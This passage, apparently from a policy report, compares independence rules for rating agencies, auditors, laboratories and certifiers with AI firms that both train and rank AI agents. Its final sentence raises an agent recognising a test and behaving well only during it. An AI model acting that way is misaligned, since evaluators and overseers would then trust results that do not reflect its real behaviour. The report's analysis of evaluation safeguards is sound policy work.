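The 10% limit covers revenue from every type of service, so an equivalent rule for AI evaluators would count training sales. Some dual-role firms would have trouble meeting it. About 91% of Mercor's revenue comes from companies that build foundation models, so if it has eight or fewer such customers, at least one must provide more than 10% of its revenue.

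In 2009, the SEC banned rating agencies from rating structures they had advised on. According to Mondaq (2009), the SEC was concerned that agencies were "in effect, rating their own work" and decided that no safeguard could manage this conflict. It also acknowledged that recommendations can be hard to distinguish from ordinary feedback. An analyst who tells a bank that its AAA tranche is slightly too large has not formally recommended anything, but the bank knows what to change. For this reason, Baghai and Becker doubt that the ban has changed much. The same problem would arise if an evaluator explained in detail why an AI agent failed.

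The SEC addressed ratings shopping in another amendment in December 2009. A bank that hires an agency to rate a complex security must give other agencies access to the same information, so they can publish their own ratings without being hired. An equivalent rule for AI would require a developer that arranges a private evaluation to give other evaluators the same access.

In 2014 the SEC adopted the ban on involving sales staff in ratings, along with stricter requirements for internal controls. Its commissioners disagreed about the new rules. Treasury & Risk's *Credit Raters Face New SEC Rules* (2014) quotes Luis Aguilar as saying that inspections were still finding agencies that did not follow their own procedures. Michael Piwowar voted against the controls because he found them too prescriptive, and he thought the sales ban was too broad.

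Enforcement in 2015 confirmed that problems continued. S&P settled charges that included fraud and inadequate internal controls. The SEC (2015) also found that S&P had failed to keep records explaining why some ratings differed from its model's results. Such records would help an outsider judge adjustments like those Griffin and Tang studied.

A more recent case involved the separation between sales and ratings. In 2017, S&P gave the issuer of a mortgage-backed security preliminary rating feedback that contained a calculation error. S&P had not rated a security of this kind in more than two years, and its sales staff were pleased to have the business back. Over five days, they pressed the analysts to issue a rating that matched the mistaken feedback. Their messages went through the compliance department, as company rules required, but some of the pressure still reached the analysts. S&P reported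 the episode itself and paid a $2.5 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2022).

Fitch's chief executive had worried about this in 2001, except that here a preliminary opinion had created the pressure. The SEC did not have to prove that the final rating was wrong, because sales staff violate the rule merely by trying to influence a rating. A similar rule would be useful in agent testing, where a small change to a score would be hard to detect. But S&P's report of its own conduct does not show how many similar cases remain unknown.

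European Union law has stricter limits on advice and ownership. A 2009 regulation bars an agency from advising a company it rates on that company's legal structure, assets, liabilities or activities, though the agency may sell certain other services, such as market forecasts. Since 2013, EU law has also barred an agency from rating a company if the same investor owns at least 10% of both.

There is evidence that ownership can affect ratings. *Does it matter who owns Moody's?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2015) studied two investors that together owned about 23.5% of Moody's from 2001 to 2010. Compared with S&P, Moody's gave more favorable ratings to companies in which these investors had important holdings, especially when the holdings were large or long-standing. A limit like the EU's would prevent Scale AI from ranking Meta's models, because Meta owns 49% of Scale.

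This evidence does not give a reliable estimate of how much the rules improved ratings. Regulators introduced many changes within a few years of a financial crisis, when agencies also had other reasons to be careful. The Indian results show that some bias can remain despite disclosure and separate subsidiaries, but not how large the bias would have been without them.

### From bonds to AI agents

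Dual-role AI firms most closely resemble credit rating agencies in selling other services to the companies they rate. In both cases, those services can help a customer get a better rating. Dual-role firms probably depend more on this income than rating agencies do. In 2014, Moody's earned $2.4 billion from ratings and $1.1 billion from its other division, so ratings were its main business. At a company like Mercor, most of the money comes from training material, and the leaderboard is partly advertising for it.

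Ratings shopping works differently for AI agents. Scale AI funds its leaderboards itself, and a developer cannot keep its agent off a public ranking by refusing to pay, but it can choose which rankings to mention in its announcements. Skreta and Veldkamp's argument suggests that this choice will mislead readers most about skills that are hard to measure, such as legal judgment, because evaluators will disagree more about them.

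Bond rating agencies mostly did not risk losing other customers by favoring one, because one company's inflated bond rating does little direct harm to another issuer. Where this risk does restrain a rater, it does more to keep the ranking in the right order than to keep the scores accurate, since no customer would object if all of them looked safer than they were.

The largest difference is how people find out that a rating was wrong. A default is a public event with a date, and Baghai and Becker could test the ratings in their sample because a default followed 706 of the 18,707 observations in that part of the study. AI agents have no equivalent. Even when a business notices that an agent has done harm, it may keep the incident private, and the developer may replace the agent before a pattern emerges. This lowers *p*. If the evaluator in the earlier example had a 1% chance of being caught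 instead of 5%, its expected loss would fall to $0.2 million, less than the $0.3 million rating fee, so it would be tempted to inflate the rating even if it sold no training material.

Outsiders can raise *p* by rerunning a public test such as APEX-Agents. They don't have to wait for an agent to cause harm, which is an advantage over bond ratings. A rerun can reveal that a firm reported the wrong score, but not that it chose tasks its customers' agents had learned to pass.

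## Bans on auditors selling other services to their clients

US law is stricter with auditors, who check whether a company's financial statements follow accounting rules, than with rating agencies. Since 2002 it has barred audit firms from selling their audit clients many kinds of non-audit services, meaning services other than the audit itself. Researchers still disagree about how much harm those services did.

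### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Congress passed the ban after the energy company Enron collapsed. In November 2001 Enron admitted overstating its profits for several years, and it filed for bankruptcy the next month. Its auditor was Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms. For 2000, Enron paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Investors could see these figures because the SEC's *Revision of the Commission's Auditor Independence Requirements*, in effect from February 2001, required most public companies to disclose what else they bought from their auditor.

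Some of the other work concerned deals that Andersen also had to audit. The Powers report, an investigation for Enron's board, found that Andersen had charged $5.7 million for advice on the partnerships that Enron used to keep debts and losses out of its accounts.

In May 2000, Andersen gave the audit committee of Enron's board a presentation, included in the exhibits from a U.S. Senate hearing, that listed high-priority risk areas in Enron's reporting and summarized fees. In February 2001, Andersen's staff discussed whether to keep Enron as a client. According to Fox News (2015), they estimated that fees from Enron could reach $100 million a year, decided that they could manage the risks, and kept the client.

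The $52 million from Enron was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so a 10% revenue limit like the one for rating agencies would not have affected Andersen. With so little of its revenue at stake, the firm should have been restrained by concern for its reputation. But the Houston partners who ran the audit depended on Enron much more than the firm did, while the whole firm shared the harm from a scandal.

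After a jury convicted Andersen in 2002, the firm gave up its licenses to audit public companies and other firms bought most of its practices, according to The Washington Times' *Arthur Andersen*. The conviction, which the Supreme Court later overturned, was for obstructing justice by destroying documents, so no court ruled on whether consulting fees had corrupted the audit. The Congressional Research Service (2002) treated that as an open question. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations faulted Enron's board for letting Andersen do consulting and internal audit work while also serving as the company's outside auditor.

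### What the US ban covers

Section 201 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, enacted in July 2002, names eight kinds of service that an auditor may not sell to a company it audits:

- bookkeeping
- designing or installing financial information systems
- appraisals and valuations
- actuarial work
- internal auditing
- management or human resources functions
- brokerage, investment advice and investment banking
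- legal services and expert services unrelated to the audit

The act also lets the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the audit regulator it created, add others.

FindLaw explains that a service is banned if it leads the auditor to audit its own work, act as the client's management, argue the client's case, or share or oppose the client's interests. An auditor that has kept a company's books would be checking its own entries. One that has hired the company's finance director would be judging that person's work, and one that has defended the company in court has taken the company's side.

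The SEC's rules allow the first five services on the list if it is reasonable to conclude that the audit will not examine the results. An auditor could therefore value something that never appears in the accounts. Most tax work also remains legal if the client's audit committee approves it, according to the Journal of Accountancy. This is a gap, since a company's tax bill does appear in its accounts. The SEC also forbids paying audit partners for selling other services to the clients they audit.

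The ban covers only services that a firm sells to companies it audits. The SEC's *Strengthening the Commission's Requirements Regarding Auditor Independence* refers to services that impair independence "if provided to an audit client." A firm may install an accounting system at one company and audit another that uses a system from someone else. It may also earn most of its money from consulting, as long as its consulting clients are not also its audit clients.

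### Stricter designs in Europe and Britain

The European Union adopted tighter rules in *Regulation (EU) No 537/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), which covers auditors of "public-interest entities," including listed companies, banks and insurers. FM magazine's *Mandatory audit firm rotation rules published in EU* (2014) describes the main change, a limit on how long a company can keep the same audit firm.

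| Rule | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Non-audit services for audit clients | Eight named kinds banned | Longer list, including some tax and advisory work |
| Cap on fees for permitted services | None | 70% of average audit fees |
| Lead audit partner | Must leave after five years, for five years | Must leave after seven years, for three years |
| Audit firm | No time limit | 10 years, or up to 20 with a new tender and 24 with joint auditors |
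| Wait before a lead auditor can take a senior finance job with the client | One year | Two years |

Once an auditor has sold permitted non-audit services to a client for three years in a row, the fee cap limits payments for those services to 70% of the average audit fee over the previous three years (Legalblog.ie, *Statutory audit of public-interest entities*). If a company paid €1 million, €1.2 million and €1.4 million for its last three audits, the average is €1.2 million and the cap is €840,000. Enron's payments to Andersen for other services in 2000 were 108% of its audit fee.

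The EU ban can also cover services sold before the audit begins. A firm that designed a company's financial technology systems in 2025 cannot audit the company's 2026 accounts, because it would be testing systems it had just built.

Even so, audit firms still have large consulting businesses under these rules. In *Closing keynote speech by Commissioner Albuquerque at the IESBA Ethics and Independence*, the EU's financial services commissioner, Albuquerque (2025), said that firms auditing public-interest entities get an average of 67% of their revenue from non-audit services.

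Britain went further by changing how the largest firms are organized. In April 2019 its competition authority recommended that the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) give their audit businesses separate boards, accounts and pay, and stop sharing profits between audit and consulting (Professional Adviser's *Big four must split audit and consultancy work says CMA*). In 2020 the Financial Reporting Council, which regulates auditors, introduced a voluntary version called operational separation. Both businesses stay in one firm, but the audit side has its own leadership and cannot depend on lasting subsidies from the rest.

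The regulator declared the transition complete in *Big Four audit firms conclude transition period of operational separation* (2024) and reported notable improvements in audit quality since 2020. It attributed these partly to wider regulatory changes, so they are weak evidence that operational separation itself raised audit quality.

EY, one of the Big Four accounting firms, planned to split its audit and consulting businesses into two companies, but abandoned the plan in April 2023 after its US leaders objected. The partners could not agree on how to divide the tax practice, since auditors also rely on tax specialists. A client-by-client ban avoids this practical problem with structural separation.

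### Changes in 2025 and 2026

None of these governments has recently moved toward stricter separation. The British government said in 2022 that it would create a new regulator and give ministers or regulators a reserve power to break up audit firms. It has since dropped both plans, according to CPIA (2026), a British organization concerned with auditing, and operational separation remains voluntary.

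Albuquerque said in September 2025 that the EU's 2014 rules had brought real improvements and that she saw no compelling case for far-reaching change. She reached this view despite the 2020 collapse of Wirecard, a German payments company, after €1.9 billion in its accounts turned out not to exist. The European Commission turned instead to the supervision of auditors, because national regulators have unequal powers, and held a consultation in April 2026 (Forvis Mazars' *Audit supervision*).

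The *Wall Street Journal* reported in December 2025 that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was considering changes to its conflict-of-interest rules for auditors (Sibayan 2025, *SEC's Chief Accountant Discusses Audit Inspections, Conflict-of-Interest Rule Changes*). Kurt Hohl, the SEC's chief accountant, denied any plan to weaken them. He said the SEC had to consider private equity firms buying into accounting firms and the growing use of AI in audits. Hohl also passed on a complaint from one company's audit committee that independence rules left it no choice of auditor (Ho 2026, *SEC Chief Accountant Hohl Dispels Rumors of Weakening Auditor Independence Rules*). Large multinationals can use only the few biggest firms, and any firm that sells them services forbidden to auditors cannot audit them.

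The SEC's first step is to update its published guidance. It also wants the PCAOB to revise or rescind its own older independence rules, which Hohl considers unnecessary (Bloomberg Law's *Auditor Ethics Guidance Ready for a Refresh, SEC Official Says* (2026)). The SEC could propose changes to its own rules in 2027 at the earliest, according to the Center for Audit Quality's *Conversation with SEC Leaders* (2026).

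### Fees and the quality of audits

The disclosures that began in 2001 let researchers test whether auditors were more lenient with companies that bought other services. Two of the best-known studies, both published in 2002, had conflicting results.

*The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* (Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, 2002) examined the fee disclosures of 3,074 companies. Companies that paid their auditor relatively more for other services were more likely to just meet or narrowly beat analysts' profit forecasts. They also had larger discretionary accruals, the part of reported profit that depends on management's estimates and ordinary business activity does not explain. Both can be signs that managers adjusted the figures and the auditor let them.

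DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, studied going-concern opinions, which auditors must issue when they doubt that a company can survive another year. Such an opinion can frighten off lenders and end the auditor's relationship with the client. Among 1,158 companies in financial distress, 96 received one for the first time. Auditors were no less likely to issue one to companies that paid them large fees for other services.

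Both results could be right, because an auditor can easily defend accepting an optimistic estimate of unpaid bills but risks a lawsuit by failing to warn about a company that then goes bankrupt. But the second study included only 96 warnings, so it could have missed a modest effect. The first study's result depends on how one measures discretionary accruals. In *Do Nonaudit Services Compromise Auditor Independence?*, Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003) repeated that study with 3,170 companies and found that much of the relationship disappeared once they took the companies' financial performance into account.

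A restatement, in which a company corrects its published accounts, is more direct evidence of a failed audit. *Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements* (Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz, 2004) compared companies that had restated their accounts for 1995 to 2000 with similar companies that had not. Its data separated fees by type of service, so the researchers could check Congress's list of banned services.

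| Service bought from the auditor | Relationship with restatements |
|---|---|
| Financial information systems (banned in 2002) | No significant increase |
| Internal auditing (banned in 2002) | No significant increase |
| Tax services (mostly still allowed) | Fewer restatements |
| Unspecified services | Some increase |

This weakens the case for the ban, since the two forbidden services looked harmless. The tax result suggests that an auditor who prepares a company's tax returns learns things that help with the audit. But companies that bought tax services from their auditor may have been better run.

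Later studies have tried to separate this gain in knowledge from other effects. Koh, Rajgopal and Srinivasan (2013), in *Non-audit Services and Financial Reporting Quality*, used disclosures from 1978 to 1980 and found better financial reporting where auditors had supplied other services, especially work on information systems. But Beardsley, Imdieke and Omer (2021), in *The Distraction Effect of Non-Audit Services on Audit Quality*, found lower audit quality in offices that put more emphasis on other services. They attribute this to auditors' attention going elsewhere, which can happen even if nobody is trying to please a client.

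Future fees may matter more than current ones. *Future Nonaudit Service Fees and Audit Quality* (Causholli, Chambers and Payne, 2014) found that before Sarbanes-Oxley, audits were worse at some companies that later bought more services from their auditor. A study of current fees alone would miss this pattern. The Enron case fits it, since Andersen thought its fees from Enron could reach $100 million a year.

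### Why fee studies struggle to show cause

If a company pays its auditor large consulting fees and later restates its accounts, a recent takeover could have caused both. Companies that are growing quickly or have just taken over a rival need more advice, and their accounts are harder to get right. Researchers adjust for size, growth and debt, but they cannot adjust for everything a finance director knows when deciding which services to buy.

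The gains and losses from selling other services can also cancel out. Suppose 100 companies each have one serious error in their accounts, and auditors who sell no other services find and correct 80 of the errors. Auditors who also consult for the companies know them better and find 90, but leave ten uncorrected to protect their contracts. Both groups correct 80 errors, so a study would find no difference, even though the consulting auditors knowingly left ten serious errors in place. Under a rule that kept the knowledge but removed the contracts, auditors would have corrected ten more.

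Baghai and Becker largely avoided the first problem by studying credit ratings, because several agencies rate the same company, whereas most companies have only one auditor. Several evaluators can also test the same AI agent, so researchers could make a similar comparison using published scores if firms that both train and certify agents disclosed their customers.

Studies that use recent data cover mainly tax work and other services that regulators consider safer, because auditors can no longer sell their audit clients the services that worried Congress most. A finding that the permitted services do little harm does not show that lifting the ban would be safe.

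### Bias without a consulting contract

Experiments can assign people to a side at random, so the choice of client cannot explain the results. In Moore and colleagues' study, working auditors were more lenient when they imagined that the company had hired them, although nobody had offered them consulting work. Section 201 does not address that pressure. Project On Government Oversight's *Accounting's Big Lie* centers on it in arguing against the present system, in which companies still choose, pay and can dismiss their auditors.

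Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore (2002) argue in *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* that most of auditors' bias is unconscious. Their proposals include a full ban on consulting, fixed audit contracts during which the client cannot dismiss the auditor, and a ban on auditors taking jobs with clients. They argue that penalties for dishonesty would help less, because a biased auditor usually believes the figures are correct.

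Such a bias can depend on when people learn which side they are on. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) had pairs of people read the evidence from a motorcycle accident case and negotiate a settlement as the two sides. When people knew their side before reading, 28% of the pairs failed to agree, compared with 6% when they learned it only afterward. Apparently they read the same evidence differently once they knew what they wanted it to show. An evaluator of AI agents could guard against this by settling disputed grading decisions before anyone knows whose agent is involved.

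Disclosure may be a poor substitute for a ban. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, asked people to estimate the value of a jar of coins with help from an adviser who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was high. They suggested about $20 on average when they could keep this secret and about $24 when they had to disclose it, perhaps because they felt freer to exaggerate once they had given a warning. The estimators discounted the advice, but not by enough to offset the bias.

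These experiments involve small stakes and mostly people without professional training. Some evidence also suggests that professional groups can counteract the bias. In *An Experimental Investigation of Self-Serving Biases in an Auditing Trust Game*, King (2002) found that participants playing auditors trusted managers too much when acting alone, but not when they belonged to groups that pressured members to follow a common norm. Accountants have professional bodies, licenses and a long code of ethics to create that pressure, while AI evaluators so far have much less of this.

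### The same ban for training environments

Designing a financial information system is the service on the US list closest to selling a training environment. An auditor that designed the system would be checking figures its own work produced, much as an evaluator that sold the environment would be measuring behavior its own product shaped. If a vendor sells a developer a simulated shop for training a customer service agent and then certifies that agent, it is judging a product it helped make. A rule modeled on section 201 would bar the vendor from doing both.

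The exception for results that the audit will not examine would also apply to AI ratings. A vendor that sold a developer chemistry tasks might still rate its customer service agent, because the rating would not test what the chemistry tasks taught. The payment would still create a financial interest, which a cap on fees could limit. In the earlier example, a cap of 70% of the $0.3 million rating fee would cut the $4 million training contract to $210,000. For a firm like Scale AI, which pays for its own leaderboards, the cap would be zero.

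If the vendor sells only to other developers, the reasons for the ban mostly do not apply, because the vendor has not helped to train the agent it is rating and earns nothing from that agent's developer. A client-by-client rule would allow this, as it allows Deloitte to audit one bank and advise another.

Such a rule works less well when a vendor sells the same environment widely, partly because the agent being rated may have trained in it even if its developer was never a customer. For example, Applied Compute trained GLM-4.7 on Mercor's tasks, although neither company had created that model. Patronus AI's FinanceBench is available to anyone. A developer can also train its agent on the recorded work of another agent that has practiced in the environment. A rule that covers only contracts between the evaluator and the developer would miss all three cases, so the evaluator would also need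 to know which environments went into the agent's training.

Under a strict ban, the more developers a vendor sold to, the fewer agents it could rate. Firms like Mercor and Patronus would have to choose between selling to the leading developers and ranking them. Developers might then find that every evaluator with the right expertise was already working for them, which was the complaint Hohl passed on from one company.

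This kind of ban would barely restrict a vendor with a single large customer. The vendor could not rate that customer's agent, but it could rate all of the customer's competitors. Because a leaderboard ranks companies against one another, the vendor could help its customer by giving the competitors low scores. An auditor in the same position has little to gain from harshness, because an audit does not rank companies.

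## How testing laboratories and certifiers are kept apart from those they test

Under the auditing rules, a vendor could not rate a developer that buys its training environments, but it could still rate that developer's competitors. Some product-testing rules close this gap by barring an assessor from making either the product it assesses or products that compete with it. Product testing also uses accreditation to check the assessors.

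### Accreditation step by step

A laboratory that measures lead in drinking water, for example, can seek accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025, a published standard that sets out what a competent and impartial laboratory has to do. It applies to an accreditor, which in the United States can be a program of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST asks the laboratory to name its owners and to provide a chart of the relationships that bear on its testing, its management documents and a list of the exact tests for which it wants recognition (NIST, 2020). The accreditor should therefore learn of any conflict of interest through ownership before anyone visits the laboratory.

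Assessors then inspect the laboratory. In Britain, they conduct interviews, review records in detail and watch the staff at work, according to *Overview of accreditation process* (2022) by UKAS, the country's accreditor. Under the regulation that Lexaris reproduces, the US program can require a second visit at the laboratory's expense if the assessors find serious problems.

The laboratory also takes proficiency tests, in which several laboratories measure the same kind of sample and an organizer compares their results. A common way to score a result is

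*z* = (*x* − *X*)/*σ*

where *x* is the laboratory's result, *X* is the accepted value and *σ* is the spread that the organizer considers acceptable. By convention, a *z* between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, and one beyond 3 in either direction is not. Suppose the water sample contains 10 micrograms of lead per liter and *σ* is 1. A laboratory that reports 11.2 has a *z* of 1.2 and passes. One that reports 6.5 has a *z* of −3.5 and fails.

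Proficiency tests measure a laboratory's competence better than its honesty. Laboratories usually know which samples are tests, so a laboratory that underreports lead for paying clients can still report the correct amount to the test's organizer.

Accreditation also expires. According to IAS's *Chapter 3 Accreditation* (2024), training material from an American accreditor, a cycle may last no more than five years, with an on-site assessment at least every two years. Some accreditors check more often. ANAB's *MS Accreditation Manual* (2022), which covers certifiers, requires at least one office assessment a year and at least one audit that ANAB's staff observe.

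If a laboratory stops meeting the conditions, the US program can suspend or revoke its accreditation, and it publishes the names of the laboratories affected. The 2026 standard for inspection bodies requires a body that finds a fault in its own inspections to work out which past results the fault affected and, where necessary, tell clients and recall reports. Mercor voluntarily did something similar when it withdrew the scores of agents that gave hedged answers.

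Accreditation does not eliminate financial conflicts of interest. The US program covers its costs with fees from the laboratories it accredits, so it has a mild version of the conflict it looks for in them. Accreditation can also stall for lack of staff and money. In March 2026, NIST's *NVLAP Lab Bulletin LB-163-2026* (2026) announced a pause in new applications from laboratories that test cryptography and security products, because the government program that oversees their work lacked resources.

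### Rules for laboratories, inspectors and certifiers

The standards become stricter as an assessor moves from measuring a product to vouching for it.

| Standard | Whom it covers | Main rule on separation |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing laboratories | Keep looking for risks to impartiality, and resist commercial and financial pressure |
| ISO/IEC 17020, type A | Independent inspection bodies | Do not design, make, supply, own or use the inspected item or a competing one |
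| ISO/IEC 17020, type non-A | Other inspection bodies | Separate inspection from other work, and normally let nobody inspect an item they designed or made |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Certifiers of products, processes and services | Do not design or make the certified product, or consult for clients |
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Certifiers of management systems | Do not sell management system consulting, and wait two years if a related body advised the client |

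ISO/IEC 17025 does not require a laboratory to be independent, so a car manufacturer's own laboratory can be accredited to it. The clauses that ACCREDIA (2022), Italy's accreditor, quotes make the laboratory responsible for its impartiality and require it to keep identifying risks to that impartiality, including those from its activities and relationships. A firm that both trains and certifies AI agents could therefore seek accreditation as a testing laboratory without giving up its training business, but it would have to convince the accreditor that it had the conflict under control.

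Inspection bodies examine an item and judge whether it meets requirements, as an elevator inspector does. Their standard, ISO/IEC 17020, has a new edition. UKAS's *ISO/IEC 17020 Transition* dates it to 27 March 2026 and gives inspection bodies three years to change over. The old edition had three degrees of independence, called types A, B and C, but the new one has only type A and type non-A.

A type A inspection body cannot belong to a company that makes, supplies or uses the inspected items or "similar competitive items," according to *ISO/IEC 17020:2026 Gap Analysis* (2026) by NATA, Australia's accreditor. It also cannot share owners, owner-appointed directors or senior managers with such a company unless they have no way to influence an inspection. An inspection body may be type A for one kind of work and non-A for another, so readers of an inspection report need to know which type applies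 to it.

A type A rule would stop a developer from inspecting its rivals' agents. It is less clear whether the rule would stop Mercor, which sells training tasks but does not supply the agents. Surge AI would have more difficulty meeting the rule, because it trained its own version of GLM 4.6 and compared it with other companies' models.

ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for product certifiers, bars a certifier from offering its clients consultancy, which includes "participation in" designing or manufacturing a product to be certified (IAS, *ISO/IEC 17065 Sample Checklist*, 2021). Training is part of how a developer makes an agent, so the ban could reasonably cover a vendor that builds environments for one particular agent. A vendor that sells off-the-shelf environments could reply that it sells a tool and has no part in the design.

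The same standard allows a certifier to certify a client's product when a sister company sells the consulting, as long as the certifier does not control that company and the relationship does not compromise the certifier's impartiality. The certifier's managers and the people who make certification decisions may not be involved in the sister company, and the sister company's staff may not be involved in those decisions. A type A inspection body would also have to show that the shared owners could not influence its work. These rules date from 2012. A final draft of a new edition was open for public comment in Germany until 28 October 2026, according to DIN (2026), the German standards body.

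European Accreditation's *Consultancy, and the Independence of Conformity Assessment Bodies* (2020), a more detailed guide to the side businesses a certifier may run, bars a certifier from developing products in the field it certifies. A certifier that developed a product for a client would be reviewing its own work, and one that did so for another manufacturer would be helping a competitor of its clients. A vendor that has one large training customer and rates only that customer's rivals would have the second conflict.

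The guide also distinguishes explaining a failure from fixing it, a distinction that the rules for credit rating agencies leave unclear. A certifier may analyze why a product failed if it delivers only a diagnosis and its technicians commit in writing not to recommend solutions. Under similar conditions, it may run tests for a manufacturer during the design phase. In agent testing, an evaluator could report that an agent issued refunds without the customer's consent in 12 conversations, but selling the developer 1,000 tasks that teach the agent to ask first would count as a solution.

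### The two-year gap

ISO/IEC 17021-1 covers certifiers of management systems, the policies and routines through which an organization controls something such as quality or data security. People often summarize its rule as a two-year wait after consulting, but a certifier may not sell management system consulting at all. The two years apply to less direct connections. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditor, gives the wording for three of them:

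- If a body with a relationship to the certifier advised the client, the certifier should wait two years before it certifies the client's management system.
- If the certifier carried out the client's internal audits, it should also wait two years.
- If an individual auditor advised the client, the certifier should keep that person off the client's certification for two years.

The standard calls each two-year wait a "recognized mitigation" of the threat, which implies that the wait reduces the threat but may not remove it. The client must also state in its application who advised it, so the certifier does not have to find this out itself. None of the six dual-role firms gives readers the equivalent information about the developers it scores.

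The rule for individuals matters because auditing and consulting draw on the same experts. European Accreditation's *Question 33.1 Impartiality* describes several certifiers that use contract auditors, most of whom also work as consultants. Lawyers and bankers who write training tasks for one vendor and test tasks for another would create a similar overlap, even if the vendors were unconnected.

Two years would be a long wait in AI, since developers often replace a model within months. But it might not be long enough to end self-review if a developer reuses purchased tasks to train each new model.

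### Certificates for AI management systems

One of these standards, ISO/IEC 17021-1, already has a supplement for AI. ISO (2025) published the supplement, ISO/IEC 42006, in July 2025. It adds requirements for bodies that certify the management system described in ISO/IEC 42001, which covers the AI that an organization develops or uses.

It bars certifiers from advising these clients on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk. It also bars them from recommending specific solutions for a client's AI systems, wording that could cover selling the client environments to train an agent. The ban on internal audits still applies if the certifier calls the audit an "inspection" or an "assessment." If a client refuses to show confidential material such as source code, the certifier must decide whether it can do an adequate audit without that material, and postpone the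 audit if it cannot.

An ISO 42001 certificate covers an organization's processes, not the behavior of its agents. An auditor might confirm that a developer has a procedure for assessing risks, follows it and keeps records, but the developer's customer service agent could still give a customer the wrong refund. The certificate must state that it does not authorize the labeling of products, so a developer that advertised an agent as "ISO 42001 certified" would be misusing it. Certifying an agent would require a product scheme under ISO/IEC 17065 and a standard for how the agent should behave. The EU's AI Act also has independence rules for the bodies that assess some high-risk AI systems.

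### Garages that test and repair cars

Car emissions testing allows a comparison between assessors that sell related services and those that do not. In many US states, the garage that tests a car can also repair it, so it may be tempted to fail a clean car to sell a repair, or to pass a dirty one to keep the customer. A test-only station cannot sell repairs, but drivers still choose and pay it, so it may also be tempted to pass dirty cars.

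In 1992 the US Environmental Protection Agency assumed that vehicle inspection programs achieved only half the emission reductions of test-only programs if they let the same garages test and repair cars. California, which had thousands of such garages, objected. It settled on a mixed system that sent the cars most likely to be dirty to test-only stations. In 1995 Congress stopped the agency from automatically applying the 50% discount.

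Testing stations have a strong incentive to please drivers. In *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?*, Hubbard (2002) found that California drivers were 30% more likely to return to a station that had passed their car than to one that had failed it. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) reached a similar conclusion in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, using 28 million tests from more than 11,000 facilities in New York. Facilities with more local competitors passed cars at higher rates.

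California checked its Smog Check stations by pulling cars over at random and testing them at the roadside. *Evaluation of the California Smog Check Program Using Random Roadside Data* (Sierra Research, 2009) used data from 2003 to 2006 and found that, of the older cars that had failed an official test and later passed one, 49% failed again at the roadside. Some repairs may have worn off, but a rate that high also suggests that stations had passed cars they should have failed.

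California then moved from judging the stations that test high-risk cars by their type of business toward judging them by their results. Since 2013, a garage that also does repairs has been able to test these cars if its record is good enough. That record includes how the cars it passed perform at their next inspection, often at another station. The change does not prove that separating testing from repair had failed, because the state never assigned cars to the two kinds of station at random, and test-only stations received dirtier cars.

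Mexico City shows more directly that cheating can persist despite separation. Its licensed centers test cars but do not repair them. Oliva (2015), in *Environmental Regulations and Corruption*, estimated that at least 9.6% of owners of old cars paid a bribe of about $20 to pass. Technicians tested a clean car and recorded its readings as the dirty car's. Oliva detected this from suspiciously similar readings in consecutive tests.

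### Changing who pays the auditor in Gujarat

The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants with high pollution potential had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The state already licensed the auditors and limited how many years in a row they could audit one plant, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

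Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe the experiment in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They randomly chose 233 of 473 plants for a new system, while the others continued as before. The new system made several changes at once:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover real measurements.
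- Independent technicians revisited a random sample of plants and repeated the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the repeated ones.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), when 59% actually did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it was not.

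Accurate reports also led the plants to cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants under the old system, mostly because the worst polluters improved.

Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully at the plants in the new one. They could measure pollution correctly when they had a reason to, so a lack of skill could not explain their false readings elsewhere, and a proficiency test would have missed the problem. Licensing and rotation had not solved it either.

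The experiment introduced its changes together, so it cannot show how much random assignment, central payment or re-checks would have achieved alone. The old system was also unusually corrupt. Reported and true violation rates differed by 52 percentage points, compared with eight in Moore and colleagues' experiment. Central payment and re-checks might therefore achieve less with AI evaluators who already try to be accurate. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment in 2015.

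### Two failures of certification

A certifier's formal independence did not prevent fraud in breast implants. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) held a European certificate from TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier that did not make implants. For years PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. French inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, after about 300,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants.

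TÜV Rheinland mainly assessed PIP's quality system and design documents. According to the EU Court of Justice (2017) in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland*, TÜV Rheinland visited the manufacturer eight times between November 1998 and March 2008, always with advance notice, and did not inspect its business records or order tests of the implants. PIP's staff hid the evidence before the auditors arrived. Purchase records could have shown that the company was buying too little approved gel for the number of implants it sold.

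The court decided that the rules then in force did not generally require a certifier to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. A certifier had to take all necessary steps only when it had evidence of a problem. The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices now requires an unannounced audit, with tests of samples, at least once every five years.

A ban on consulting would not have helped in the PIP case, because the problem was that the certificate relied on processes and documents the manufacturer controlled. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has the same limitation. Even a test of the agent itself can fail in this way if the agent recognizes the test and behaves well only then, much as PIP's factory did on audit days.

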